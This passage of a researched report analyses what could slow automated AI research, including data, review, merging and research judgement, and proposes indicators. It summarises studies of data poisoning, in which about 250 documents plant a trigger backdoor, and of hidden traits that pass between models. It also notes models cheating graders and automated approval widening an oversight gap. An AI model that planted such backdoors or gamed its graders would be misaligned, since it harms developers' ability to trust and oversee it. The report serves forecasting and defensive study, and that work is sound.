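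*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to worry less. LoRA is a cheap training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of all of a model's weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, as laboratories do in their main runs. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training and in 13% without it, close to the untrained model's 9%.

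However, training all of a student model's weights may not be a reliable defence. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) studied 16 traits in small student models trained this way and concluded that such traits "always slip through the channel left open" by a filter.

A trait matters for the loop if it survives many generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to prefer owls, then trained a student on numbers the teacher wrote. That student wrote numbers to train the next one, and so on for ten generations. The teacher mentioned owls in every answer, the first student in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. After the first student, the trait weakened by only about 10% per generation. When Vo and colleagues removed the usual system prompt, the tenth student never mentioned owls, but its internal activity still showed the preference, so a laboratory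 could easily miss such a trait.

In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the traits themselves. Cloud and colleagues worked mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but the later studies used only small models. Vo and colleagues also chose two of their three chains because the teachers' data passed the filter well. The experiments are evidence that a fault could spread from model to model, but not that one has ever delayed a leading laboratory.

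### Tampered and withdrawn data

Outsiders can also plant faults in training data on purpose. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which becomes impractical as the data grows.

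For the largest models, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. If clean documents are about as long as the tampered ones, there were about 155 million of them. A detector that found all 250 tampered documents but wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would produce 155,000 false alarms. At a minute each, a person would need about 2,600 hours to check them. If records instead showed that the bad documents came from a handful of websites, the laboratory could drop those sites in an afternoon.

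Later training removes some of the damage. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) inserted biased comments into public discussion pages in the training data, which made models prefer one named option over another. After the models were trained to follow instructions, the smallest kept about 40% of this bias and the larger ones kept less than 15%. Souly and colleagues also found that more training on clean data slowly weakened a planted behaviour, but they could not predict how quickly.

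Laboratories may also have to withdraw accurate data because a licence has ended, a court has ruled against them or a person wants private information deleted. They can easily leave the data out of the next training run if their records show where it is, but removing its influence from a finished model is much harder and could mean retraining the model.

There is little evidence that any of this slows research. The clearest recent interruption followed a March security breach at Mercor, a company that hires experts to write training data and judge models' answers. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach and had not resumed it by late July. It isn't known whether this delayed any of Meta's models, and Meta could have used one of several competing suppliers.

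### Whether models can supply their own training tasks

There is a good case that data is no longer scarce. In maths and programming, one model can write a problem, another can attempt it, and a program can check the result. One of Forethought's interviewees imagined an organisation of AI copies working on scientific problems, whose joint output would train the next model. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that most algorithmic progress helps models get more out of the same data.

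But this works only as well as the checking. Suppose 70% of the generated solutions are right. If a checker accepts 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, about 4% of the resulting training data is wrong. On tasks where nobody can define a good answer precisely, the checker might accept half of the wrong ones, which would raise that share to about 18%.

Barber and Denain collected views for Epoch AI's newsletter from 18 people at laboratories and at start-ups that sell training tasks, and they call the supply of good tasks a key bottleneck. Their sources found it fairly easy to hire experts but hard to manage them, check their work and make sure they weren't just using a language model. Graders need many rounds of repair before models stop finding ways to cheat.

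Each better model also needs a new supply of harder tasks, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves. One of Barber and Denain's sources suggested discarding a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, says building practice versions of websites takes a lot of routine engineering, so laboratories have outsourced much of it.

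Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a laboratory spends around $2,400 of compute training on each. If 30% of its tasks are faulty, it wastes an average of about $720 of compute per task, so it would gain by paying up to that much more per task for checks that removed all the faults. When tasks are scarce, it therefore makes sense for laboratories to pay more for good ones, and they can afford to. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments, while OpenAI's research compute for 2026 is projected to cost about $19 billion.

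Spending on expert data is rising fast. According to 茄子, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, about 91% of it from companies that build large models. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reported that the company raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value in October 2025. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor also hopes to sell to Chinese developers. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that better models increase the demand for expert knowledge, although he has an obvious interest in saying so.

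Mercor's growing revenue is weak evidence of a shortage. Some of it may have come from a rival, Scale AI, which had revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024 before Meta absorbed most of the company. If experts were getting scarce, they could also demand a larger share of Mercor's revenue, but its costs, which are mostly payments to experts, fell from about 73% of revenue last year to 67% in the second quarter. Model developers paid Mercor about 6% as much in those six months as Anthropic alone spent on compute. However, Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of laboratories' total spending on data, so one supplier's accounts have to serve as a proxy for the whole market.

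The research loop may not need the scarcest data. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A lack of good data on law or medicine could hold back the broad capabilities while research continues to accelerate. A capability index that covers many subjects might then flatten even though the loop had not stalled. The main exception is judgement about which research is worth doing, which is useful in the loop and hard to score automatically. For now, expert data looks more like a rising cost than a limit on the loop.

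### What to measure

The share of training data with a full record should count each piece once for every time it is used in training. Suppose a laboratory trains a model once on a trillion words of web text with good records and ten times on 10 billion generated words with none. The generated text is 1% of the data but 9% of the words processed during training. A full record for generated data must also cover the training data of the model that produced it. If 90% of the data has a record at each step, only 73% has an unbroken record after three steps. *DebugLM* (2026) trains a model to name the dataset behind an answer on request, which may make records easier to use.

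Time spent removing leaked questions is harder to interpret, because it rises both when leaks get worse and when a laboratory gets more careful. It is more useful alongside the gap between scores on the original test and on a freshly altered version. If both rise, the cleaning isn't removing leaks as fast as they appear. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) describes a check that takes less work, in which a model solves the same problem several times in separate sessions. Nearly identical solutions suggest that the model memorized the answer, at least for problems with many good solutions. Newer models that have already learned a published result, as in InnovationEval, need the same check.

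Prices are the best public sign of a shortage, but only if they are compared for the same kind of task. Barber and Denain's sources say an exclusive task costs four to five times as much as one the seller can also offer to other laboratories. If a non-exclusive task costs $1,000 and the exclusive share of purchases rises from zero to 20%, the average price rises to about $1,700 with no change in supply. Longer tasks also cost more. In a shortage, the price of a given type of task would rise while the number delivered stayed flat.

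The most direct sign is the number of days lost to data faults. Suppose a laboratory discovers a bad dataset on day 40 of a 60-day training run. If its records show that training first used this data on day 25, the laboratory can go back to a copy of the model saved just before then and lose 15 days. Without that record, it has to start again and lose all 40. This figure has to come from the laboratories, because outsiders would see only that the model was late, which could just as well be due to a lack of processors or a safety review.

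## Testing whether human judgement, review and merging are the limit

A model can also be late because finished work is waiting for a person. Integration overhead is the work people still have to do after a small test succeeds: deciding whether the result is worth pursuing, reviewing the code, combining it with other changes, trying it on a larger model and approving its use.

A good result can fail at any of these steps. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that in about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best possible result. It reports that the agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so a forecaster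 who counted discoveries would have overestimated its value.

Conflicts between changes also grow faster than the number of changes. Ten changes form 45 pairs, and forty form 780. If one pair in a hundred conflicts, a laboratory that goes from ten changes to forty can expect about eight conflicts instead of 0.45. Merging changes one at a time makes conflicts easier to find but doesn't reduce their number.

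### How a review queue builds up

Suppose a laboratory's reviewers can handle 100 changes a week. They keep up when researchers submit 80 a week. If submissions rise to 120, the backlog grows by 20 a week. After ten weeks, 200 changes are waiting, so a new one waits two weeks.

Delay rises steeply even before submissions reach capacity, because changes arrive irregularly and some take much longer to review than others. A standard queueing formula puts the average time from submission to the end of review at

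1 / (capacity − submissions)

weeks. (It treats the reviewers as one team that handles one change at a time.) With a 40-hour week and a capacity of 100:

| Submissions a week | Average time to finish review |
|---|---|
| 80 | 2 working hours |
| 90 | 4 working hours |
| 95 | 8 working hours |
| 99 | 40 working hours |
| 120 | keeps rising |

Going from 80 submissions to 90 doubles the delay, although the reviewers are still free a tenth of the time.

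The bottleneck can ease just as suddenly. If an automated reviewer handles 30% of the 120 changes alone, people review only 84 a week, and a new queue would settle at an average of 2.5 hours. But the 200 changes already waiting would take about twelve more weeks to clear. The automated reviewer would also probably take the easiest changes. If the remaining changes take people 20% longer, human capacity drops to 83 a week, and the backlog starts growing again.

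Reviewers can hide a review bottleneck by reading faster. Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review* cites a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco, in which reviewers caught far fewer defects once they went past 200–400 lines in one sitting or about 500 lines an hour. At 500 lines an hour, carefully reviewing the 200 lines a colleague writes in a day takes 24 minutes. With eight times as much code, it takes 3.2 hours, or 40% of the reviewer's day. Many reviewers will skim instead, which keeps the queue short but lets more bugs through.

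### How Anthropic's bottleneck moved

When code per engineer at Anthropic had tripled in a year, the company wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that review had become a bottleneck and that many changes got only a skim. By the second quarter of 2026 the increase was eightfold. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic again called human review a bottleneck in *When AI builds itself*, and cited Amdahl's law to explain it.

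Anthropic's first remedy was an automated reviewer. Several agents look for bugs in each proposed change, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and rank what is left. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Looking at past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic estimated that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. People still had to approve every change.

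By October, approval was partly automated too, at least for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a classifier that decides whether a change needs approval from zero, one or two people. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team wants most changes to merge with no more than one person involved, who can be the author. Employees try new features before customers do, and the team can quickly switch off a feature that goes wrong.

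Agents also do much of the work between review and merging. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) says agents commonly fix failed checks, deal with reviewers' comments and resolve conflicts with other changes. *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (InfoQ, 2026) mentions one change that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Fifty rounds with a human reviewer, at one round a day, would take ten working weeks.

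From June to September, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team later reversed fell by more than 40%. If the number exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team still reversed 20% more changes in total. That is a good result for twice the output, though the figures come from Anthropic, which sells these tools. In November, Anthropic released a version for customers, Claude Ship. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Claude Ship* (2026) reports that it can approve changes under policies that each team sets. *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Meta also sorts changes by risk for automatic review.

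Anthropic (2026) reports that merges across its main codebase rose from about 2,500 a day in May to over 30,000 in September. Reviewing 30,000 changes for ten minutes each would take 625 people a full working day, so people probably don't read most of them closely. The September figure may describe only the busiest days. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 merges a day early in the month and a peak of 30,401 on September 9.

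Anthropic now says its bottleneck is the infrastructure for storing, building and automatically testing code. Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code, could not handle the volume, so a team of seven built a replacement. The company completed the move to the new system in five months.

This is the clearest public example of one bottleneck giving way to another. Review was a bottleneck by June at the latest, and by October the company was describing a different one. METR found that overall progress still accelerated. So even a real bottleneck in writing and merging software may slow the research loop only a little, perhaps because researchers can run many experiments without merging anything. Claude Code is also a product, and Anthropic may be more cautious when reviewing the software that trains its models.

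Anthropic may have only postponed some of the work it saved on review, because people may need much longer to fix a serious failure in code they have never read. According to InfoQ, the Claude Code team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code. One Anthropic employee, quoted in *When AI builds itself*, described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

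### Code that passes its tests but not review

Better code reduces reviewers' work, just as better review tools do. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an agent attempted a small set of real software tasks from METR's first developer trial. Its code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review. The set was too small to give a precise pass rate for review. For example, even if none of 15 changes had passed, the true rate could have been as high as 18%.

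Suppose each review takes half an hour. If one change in ten is good enough to merge, reviewers spend five hours for every change they accept. If half are good enough, they spend one hour. Improving the code this much has the same effect as hiring five times as many reviewers.

Newer evidence suggests that agents have improved a lot since METR's test. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though they don't all agree. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded without needing correction in 76% of sessions in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged those sessions, which is a weaker test than asking experienced maintainers whether they would merge the code, but the falling share of reversals at Claude Code also suggests improvement. METR's result probably no longer describes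 current agents, but passing tests is still a poor measure of whether code is fit to merge.

### Steps that people keep by choice

People do some of the remaining steps because AI does them badly, and others because the company wants a person to be responsible. A forecaster has to treat the two differently, because test results give some warning of when a model will be good enough to do the first kind, while managers could change the rule that requires a person for the second kind at any time, or never.

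To find out which applies, a laboratory can have an AI make the same decisions as its reviewers, without acting on the AI's answers, and compare the two sets. If two experienced reviewers agree on 85% of approvals and the AI agrees with each of them on 84%, people probably still do the step by choice. If the AI agrees with them on only 60%, it probably isn't ready to take over.

This test works badly for safety approval, which exists to catch rare and serious mistakes. If an AI makes a disastrous decision once in 1,000 cases, a laboratory has to watch about 3,000 decisions for a 95% chance of seeing one. It can collect that many code approvals in a day, but it decides whether a whole model is safe to use only a few times a year. Evidence for handing this decision to an AI will therefore accumulate very slowly, and humans may still be approving models long after they have stopped approving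 code.

Human approval of code has already become optional at Anthropic. Security work has moved in the same direction. In its account of how it secures its software, Anthropic says that automated reviews of project designs saved most of the security team's time.

A fixed approval period matters more as other work speeds up. Suppose a generation of models takes 120 days, including 15 for safety tests and approval. If all the other work becomes five times faster, the generation takes 36 days, and approval's share of the time grows from 12.5% to 42%. This slows the research loop only if researchers can't use the model while they wait. Approval for public release mostly delays customers, because laboratories use new models internally first. Approval for internal use, or for starting a large training run, delays research directly, as OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning did in the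 summer of 2026.

### Choosing what to work on

Anthropic's staff now produce far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue, so someone has to choose between them. In *When AI builds itself*, the company says people are still better than Claude at research judgement, which includes choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and recognising a dead end.

To track the gap, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. The suggestion from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, was judged better in 51% of the comparisons. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

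In these moments, the researcher had chosen badly. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If researchers choose well four times out of five, Mythos Preview's suggestion would be better about 29% of the time overall. That makes it useful for advising researchers, but not yet able to replace their judgement. The trend is more encouraging than the current rate. However, the test covers only the next step in a session, not the choice of a research programme.

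### Lambert's case for lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Tülu 3, thinks this kind of friction will last. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that AI will become central to building AI, but that losses in the process will make progress look more linear than exponential.

Lambert argues that agents are good at improving a single number, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. In post-training, he attributes over 90% of the difficulty to the last 1–3% of performance, which a team has to gain without damaging the model's other abilities. He also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

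The remaining arguments concern organisation. Lambert thinks that some people can usefully direct 30–40 agents a day, but few could think of 300–400 tasks. Managers also have to divide scarce compute between competing projects, and he doubts they will let agents freely use billions of dollars' worth of it. In a simpler version of this argument, the blogger apenwarr says that waiting for reviews cancels the gains from building faster and so prevents runaway self-improvement.

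These claims imply different forecasts. Allen's brake is a form of diminishing returns, which no new tool or manager can remove, whereas a shortage of people to direct agents is a bottleneck that could be temporary.

How long it lasts depends on how much human time each task needs. Suppose a person spends 20 minutes setting a task and checking the result. If an agent works for two hours on each task, that person can keep six agents busy. If agents work for 16 hours on each task and the person still needs only 20 minutes, the number rises to 48. But if checking also takes eight times as long, the number stays at about six. Lambert's argument is strong only if human time grows in proportion to the length of the task.

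The main reply is that agents can take over review and prioritising just as they took over coding. A reader made this case in a comment on Lambert's earlier essay, *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, April 2025). Research judgement may be trainable, because a laboratory can check whether an idea improved a small model and reward the AI if it did. It can also train models to predict the results of experiments. Managers would have a strong reason to give compute to agents whose discoveries save more compute than the agents use.

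This reader guessed that people without AI help might need 3–10 years to get from AI that does all the coding to AI that does all the research. The reader also guessed that the coding AI would make research about three times faster, which would shorten the gap to between one year and a little over three. Even on this optimistic view, human judgement could be the bottleneck for a year or more.

Some evidence has since gone against Lambert. In 2025 he said a fall in research's share of compute, relative to serving users, would be a sign that he was right. At Anthropic, the share for serving customers has fallen instead. He also expected no obvious acceleration, but METR has now measured one. His 2026 essay is harder to refute, because it predicts a big step this year and slower gains afterwards.

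### Anthropic's three scenarios

*When AI builds itself* sets out three possible futures, which differ largely in what happens to human judgement:

- **The trend stalls.** Good research judgement may not come from more compute and data, or chips and energy may run short. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely.
- **Efficiency gains compound.** AI does most of the development, while people set the direction and judge the results. Anthropic thinks this is where things are heading, with the bottleneck moving from one stage to another.
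- **AI builds its own successors.** Compute and the speed of finding more efficient methods then set the pace, and people mostly oversee and verify.

In the second scenario, 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. This is hard to reconcile with the company's own estimate that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. By Amdahl's law, if 5% of the work doesn't speed up, the company can gain at most a factor of 20. A hundredfold gain requires that share to be at most 1%, and a thousandfold gain at most 0.1%. So gains this large are possible only if AI also speeds up most of the choosing and judging, which brings the second scenario close to the third.

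The second scenario may also be short. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation from Anthropic's internal figures has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and coming close to full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones, which Lambert disputes.

### Signs that people are the limit

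The most useful measure of a laboratory's review backlog is how many weeks of work it represents. A backlog of 200 changes is two weeks of work for reviewers who handle 100 a week, but only two days for those who handle 500. Important changes need a separate count, because a long queue of minor ones may delay nothing important. The Claude Code team tracks how long changes wait for a person, along with the median and 95th percentile of human approvals per change. The median and 95th percentile of waiting time would give an early warning, since a few changes can wait a very long time while the typical wait is still short.

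Time from result to adoption is the time between confirming a finding and adding it to the main model. It has to include findings that are still waiting. Otherwise, a laboratory that confirms ten improvements a month, adopts five within two weeks and leaves the other five in a queue for half a year would report an average of under two weeks. Splitting the time into waiting for people, waiting for processors and running larger tests shows whether people are causing the delay.

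The share of changes later reversed helps show whether faster review has become careless. Each change has to be tracked for the same period, such as 30 days, or the newest ones will look too good because they have had less time to fail. The changes also have to be similar in size. If a team reverses 10 changes out of 100, then splits the same work into 200 smaller changes and still reverses 10, the share falls from 10% to 5% with no gain in quality. If agents submit smaller changes, that could explain part of the improvement at Claude Code.

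For a forecast of model progress, the most important figure is the share of confirmed improvements that reach the main model. Suppose a laboratory used to confirm 40 improvements a quarter and adopt 30. It now confirms 120 and adopts 36. Discoveries have tripled, but the model gets only 20% more improvements. Whether people are the limit depends on why the other 84 were left out. They are if most of the 84 are waiting for a decision, but more reviewers wouldn't help if most failed on a larger model or had the same effect as another change.

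Hours spent setting priorities are the hardest to interpret. They will rise as agents take over other work, even if nothing is waiting for a decision, so data like OpenAI's on how researchers spend their time can't by themselves identify a bottleneck. A rise is more worrying if agents and processors are also idle for lack of approved tasks. A laboratory can test whether it still needs people to set priorities by letting agents choose a tenth of the experiments for a month. If the agents' choices produce as many adopted improvements per processor-hour as people's, the laboratory can let agents choose more of the experiments. If they produce far fewer, human judgement is still scarce, and more agents will mostly add to the decisions waiting for people.

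## Choosing indicators and telling one bottleneck from another

A queue of decisions waiting for people doesn't prove that people are the limit. Unreliable evaluation fills the same queue, because useless changes that pass their tests reach the reviewers along with the good ones. Most signs of a stall have more than one possible cause, so a forecaster needs at least one sign for each bottleneck that the others rarely produce:

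| Bottleneck | Sign that sets it apart | Sign it shares with another | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute | Agents write more code, but the number of finished experiments of each size stays flat while processors are busy | More agents add little, as with poor coordination | The laboratory; outsiders can estimate its total compute |
| Waiting time | The interval between model generations settles near the length of the longest training run | New models come late, as with slow approval | The laboratory; outsiders see only release dates |
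| Coordination | More agents with more processors mostly produce duplicate experiments | More agents add little, as with scarce compute | The laboratory; outside researchers can run tests on public tasks |
| Evaluation | More experiments finish, but no more results hold up when someone repeats them | Work piles up in front of reviewers, as with slow merging | The laboratory and evaluators with access to its records |
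| Data | New methods need less compute to reach an old score, but new models improve less than those methods predict | The capability index flattens, as when benchmarks get too easy | The laboratory; suppliers know prices and orders |
| Review and merging | Confirmed results increase, but the number that reach the main model stays flat | Work piles up in front of reviewers, as with unreliable evaluation | The laboratory |
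| Choosing what to work on | Agents and processors stand idle because nobody has approved a task | Processors stand idle, as with slow evaluation | The laboratory |

### Finding where the extra work disappears

Compute, evaluation and merging are the easiest to separate, because they limit successive stages of the loop. Suppose a laboratory counts its work at each stage in the quarters before and after it gets a better coding agent:

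| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes coded | 400 | 1,200 | 3.0 times |
| Experiments finished | 200 | 400 | 2.0 times |
| Results confirmed | 40 | 44 | 1.1 times |
| Results adopted in the main model | 30 | 33 | 1.1 times |

The largest loss is between finished experiments and confirmed results, which suggests that evaluation is the bottleneck. Merging isn't the bottleneck, because the laboratory adopts 75% of its confirmed results in each quarter.

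However, a laboratory that was running out of good ideas would produce the same figures, and better evaluation wouldn't help it. To find out which problem it has, the laboratory can retest a random sample of the 356 experiments that didn't lead to a confirmed result, using a test that a change with no real benefit would almost never pass by luck. If 6 out of 50 turn out to be real improvements, the laboratory is missing about 43 good results a quarter, nearly as many as it confirms. If none of the 50 holds up, it is probably running out of good ideas.

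Delays can also look like bottlenecks. If a change takes two months to get from code to a confirmed result, the results confirmed in the first month after a new agent arrives still come from the old agent. A forecaster who compared that month's code with that month's results would see a shortfall in results that will disappear once the new agent's changes have had time to be confirmed. It is safer to follow all the changes coded in one month until the laboratory has adopted or rejected each one.

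### Changing an input on purpose

A laboratory can learn more by changing one input and measuring the effect. To test for a compute shortage, it can double some teams' processors. Suppose each team confirms about 20 results a quarter. At a labour speed-up of 10, doubling a team's processors should raise this to about 28 under Cobb-Douglas and 37 under CES with ρ = −1. With a single team, chance variation is about as large as the difference between these predictions. With ten teams that get the extra processors and ten that don't, the difference is about three times the standard error.

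The laboratory should choose the teams at random, since managers would otherwise favour those with the best ideas. The extra processors also shouldn't come from the comparison teams. If one team gives half its processors to another of the same size, the second has 1.5 times its old compute. Under Cobb-Douglas, the second team then looks 73% faster than the first, although it has sped up by only 22%. Results from the first few weeks can also exaggerate the gain, because a team with a backlog will start with the best experiments it had postponed.

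Checking evaluation requires a blind repeat, in which the person or agent who repeats the test doesn't know the first result or who made the change. The sample should include rejected changes as well as accepted ones. A blind repeat misses any flaw that both tests share, and it can make a correct older result look wrong. For example, a change that saved 2% of training compute in June may save nothing in September because the laboratory has since merged another change with the same effect. The repeat should therefore use June's version of the model.

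Comparing progress before and after new capacity arrives requires no experiment, but researchers usually know when the capacity is coming and may postpone work until then. Suppose a team that normally runs 20 experiments a week postpones five in each of the four weeks before a data centre opens, then runs them over the next four weeks. Its weekly count jumps from 15 to 25, even if all the new processors went to other teams. Leaving out a month on either side of the opening removes this effect. Other changes in the same months, such as new agents or new staff, can still distort the comparison. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the company's speed-up.

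One way to test whether an input is the bottleneck is to cut it, which is often cheaper than adding more. Suppose a laboratory codes 80 changes a week but can run experiments for only 16. If it halves its coding agents and still finishes 16 changes a week, coding isn't the limit. But the test has to run long enough to use up any queue of coded changes. If 64 changes are already waiting and coding drops to 8 a week, the laboratory will keep finishing 16 a week for eight weeks before its output falls.

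### How far one sign should move a forecast

Outsiders can't run these tests, so they have to combine weaker signs. Bayes' rule gives the size of each update. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that compute binds at 30%. She then learns that a laboratory is confirming no more results than before, although its agents are writing much more code. She expects to see this 70% of the time if compute binds and 35% of the time if it doesn't. Her new probability is

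(0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.35) = 0.21 / 0.455 = 46%.

If she had looked for the sign and not found it, her estimate would have fallen to 17%.

The 35% is an average over everything else that could be going on, including other bottlenecks. Unreliable evaluation, for instance, might produce this sign just as often as scarce compute:

| | Before the sign | Chance of the sign | After the sign |
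|---|---|---|---|
| Compute binds | 30% | 70% | 46% |
| Evaluation is the limit | 20% | 70% | 31% |
| Anything else | 50% | 21% | 23% |

The sign is good evidence that something is wrong, but it doesn't help her choose between compute and evaluation. Compute is still 1.5 times as likely as evaluation, as it was before she saw the sign. She should next look for a sign that is more likely under one bottleneck than the other, such as the number of finished experiments staying flat. If that happens 80% of the time when compute is the bottleneck and 20% of the time when evaluation is, seeing it makes compute six times as likely as evaluation.

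The 70% and 35% rest on little evidence, since there have been few stalls to learn from. If the sign appears 50% of the time without a compute shortage, rather than 35%, it raises her estimate only to 38%. Running the update with a range of values shows this uncertainty, which reporting only 46% would hide.

### Several signs from one source

Three signs of this strength should raise the 30% to 77%, but only if they are independent. Signs from the same source tend to appear together whatever the cause. Suppose that each further sign has an 80% chance of simply repeating the first and a 20% chance of being independent of it:

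| Signs seen | All independent | Same source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 46% |
| 2 | 63% | 48% |
| 3 | 77% | 50% |

The second and third signs together add four percentage points when they share a source, compared with 31 when they don't. So one sign from a different source adds more than several from the same source.

Anthropic's published figures often overlap like this. Lines merged per person, merges per day and the share of code that Claude writes all come from the company's code records, so a change in how agents divide up their work could affect all three. The twelvefold productivity figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, according to Brinsa. Interviews with the same staff, however many, would be only partly independent of those polls. Articles about METR's assessment of Anthropic add independent evidence only if they draw on other sources.

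### Published proposals for what to track

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI research for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress towards very advanced systems or slower progress that levels off much earlier. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) warn in *When AI Builds AI* that new data may not settle this disagreement, because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works.

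Under Bayes' rule, two forecasters can correctly draw different conclusions from the same flat results. One who expects flat results 70% of the time whether or not compute is a bottleneck has no reason to change her estimate when she sees them. A colleague who expects them 70% of the time if compute is a bottleneck, but only 35% of the time if it isn't, would raise his probability that it is from 30% to 46%. If they write down these chances before the data arrive, they can at least see what they disagree about.

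Toner and colleagues sort indicators into three groups: measures of broad AI capabilities, benchmarks for AI research skills, and signs of automation inside companies. Outsiders can follow the first two most easily, but these measure what models can do, not what delays the work around them. For example, a laboratory's agents could double their score on a research benchmark while every experiment waits for a processor. Signs from inside companies are more useful for finding a bottleneck, but outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Some governments have begun to require transparency from AI developers, though as of January 2026 the rules didn't focus on these indicators.

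Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed list in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* and recommend who should collect each measure. They suggest that companies track how researchers spend their time, how compute is split between uses, which actions agents may take without permission, and how often AI is involved in high-stakes decisions. They suggest that outside groups start with headcount and the distribution of compute, which public sources can partly reveal. These measures cover experiment compute and human judgement fairly well, but none of the eleven they recommend starting with directly measures the supply of data, the length of training runs or duplicate work by agents.

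They also propose tracking capital's share of research spending, but that share can rise even when experiment compute has not become scarcer. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion a year on staff and $2 billion on experiments, so capital's share is 67%. If it then spends another $1 billion on running research agents, the share rises to 75%. Tracking compute spending on agents and experiments separately would show that the increase came from agents.

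A company can shorten its review queue by checking less, which removes the visible bottleneck. But this widens what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. They therefore suggest looking back at how well past oversight worked, although this takes the most effort of their oversight measures. Such a study would show forecasters whether the company had relieved the bottleneck or had only reduced its checking.

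Some of the data would be too sensitive to publish, so Chan and colleagues propose that companies report it to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect business secrets but could hide a stall at one laboratory. If one laboratory's experiments stay at 100 a week while another's rise from 100 to 300, the industry total still doubles.

In spring 2026, METR made a shorter proposal, recommending that Anthropic report algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on each research input. Together, these measures would help distinguish a slowdown in finding new methods from a slowdown in training models, and would give a first guess at each input's elasticity. But they wouldn't show whether a slowdown came from bad evaluation, a long training run or slow merging.

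The other two proposals also omit merging, the work of combining a result with other changes in the main model. Both draw on the six areas of work in Owen's 2024 interviews, and their lists include ideas, experiments and the interpretation of results. By June 2026 Anthropic was calling human review its bottleneck. A forecaster who uses either list should add the time from confirmed result to adoption and the share of confirmed results adopted.

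### How a survey can hide what staff think

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Claude Opus 4.6 was too good for most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The survey's most important question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

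METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several problems, one of which is that the lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 49%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have counted none of them as expecting the outcome.

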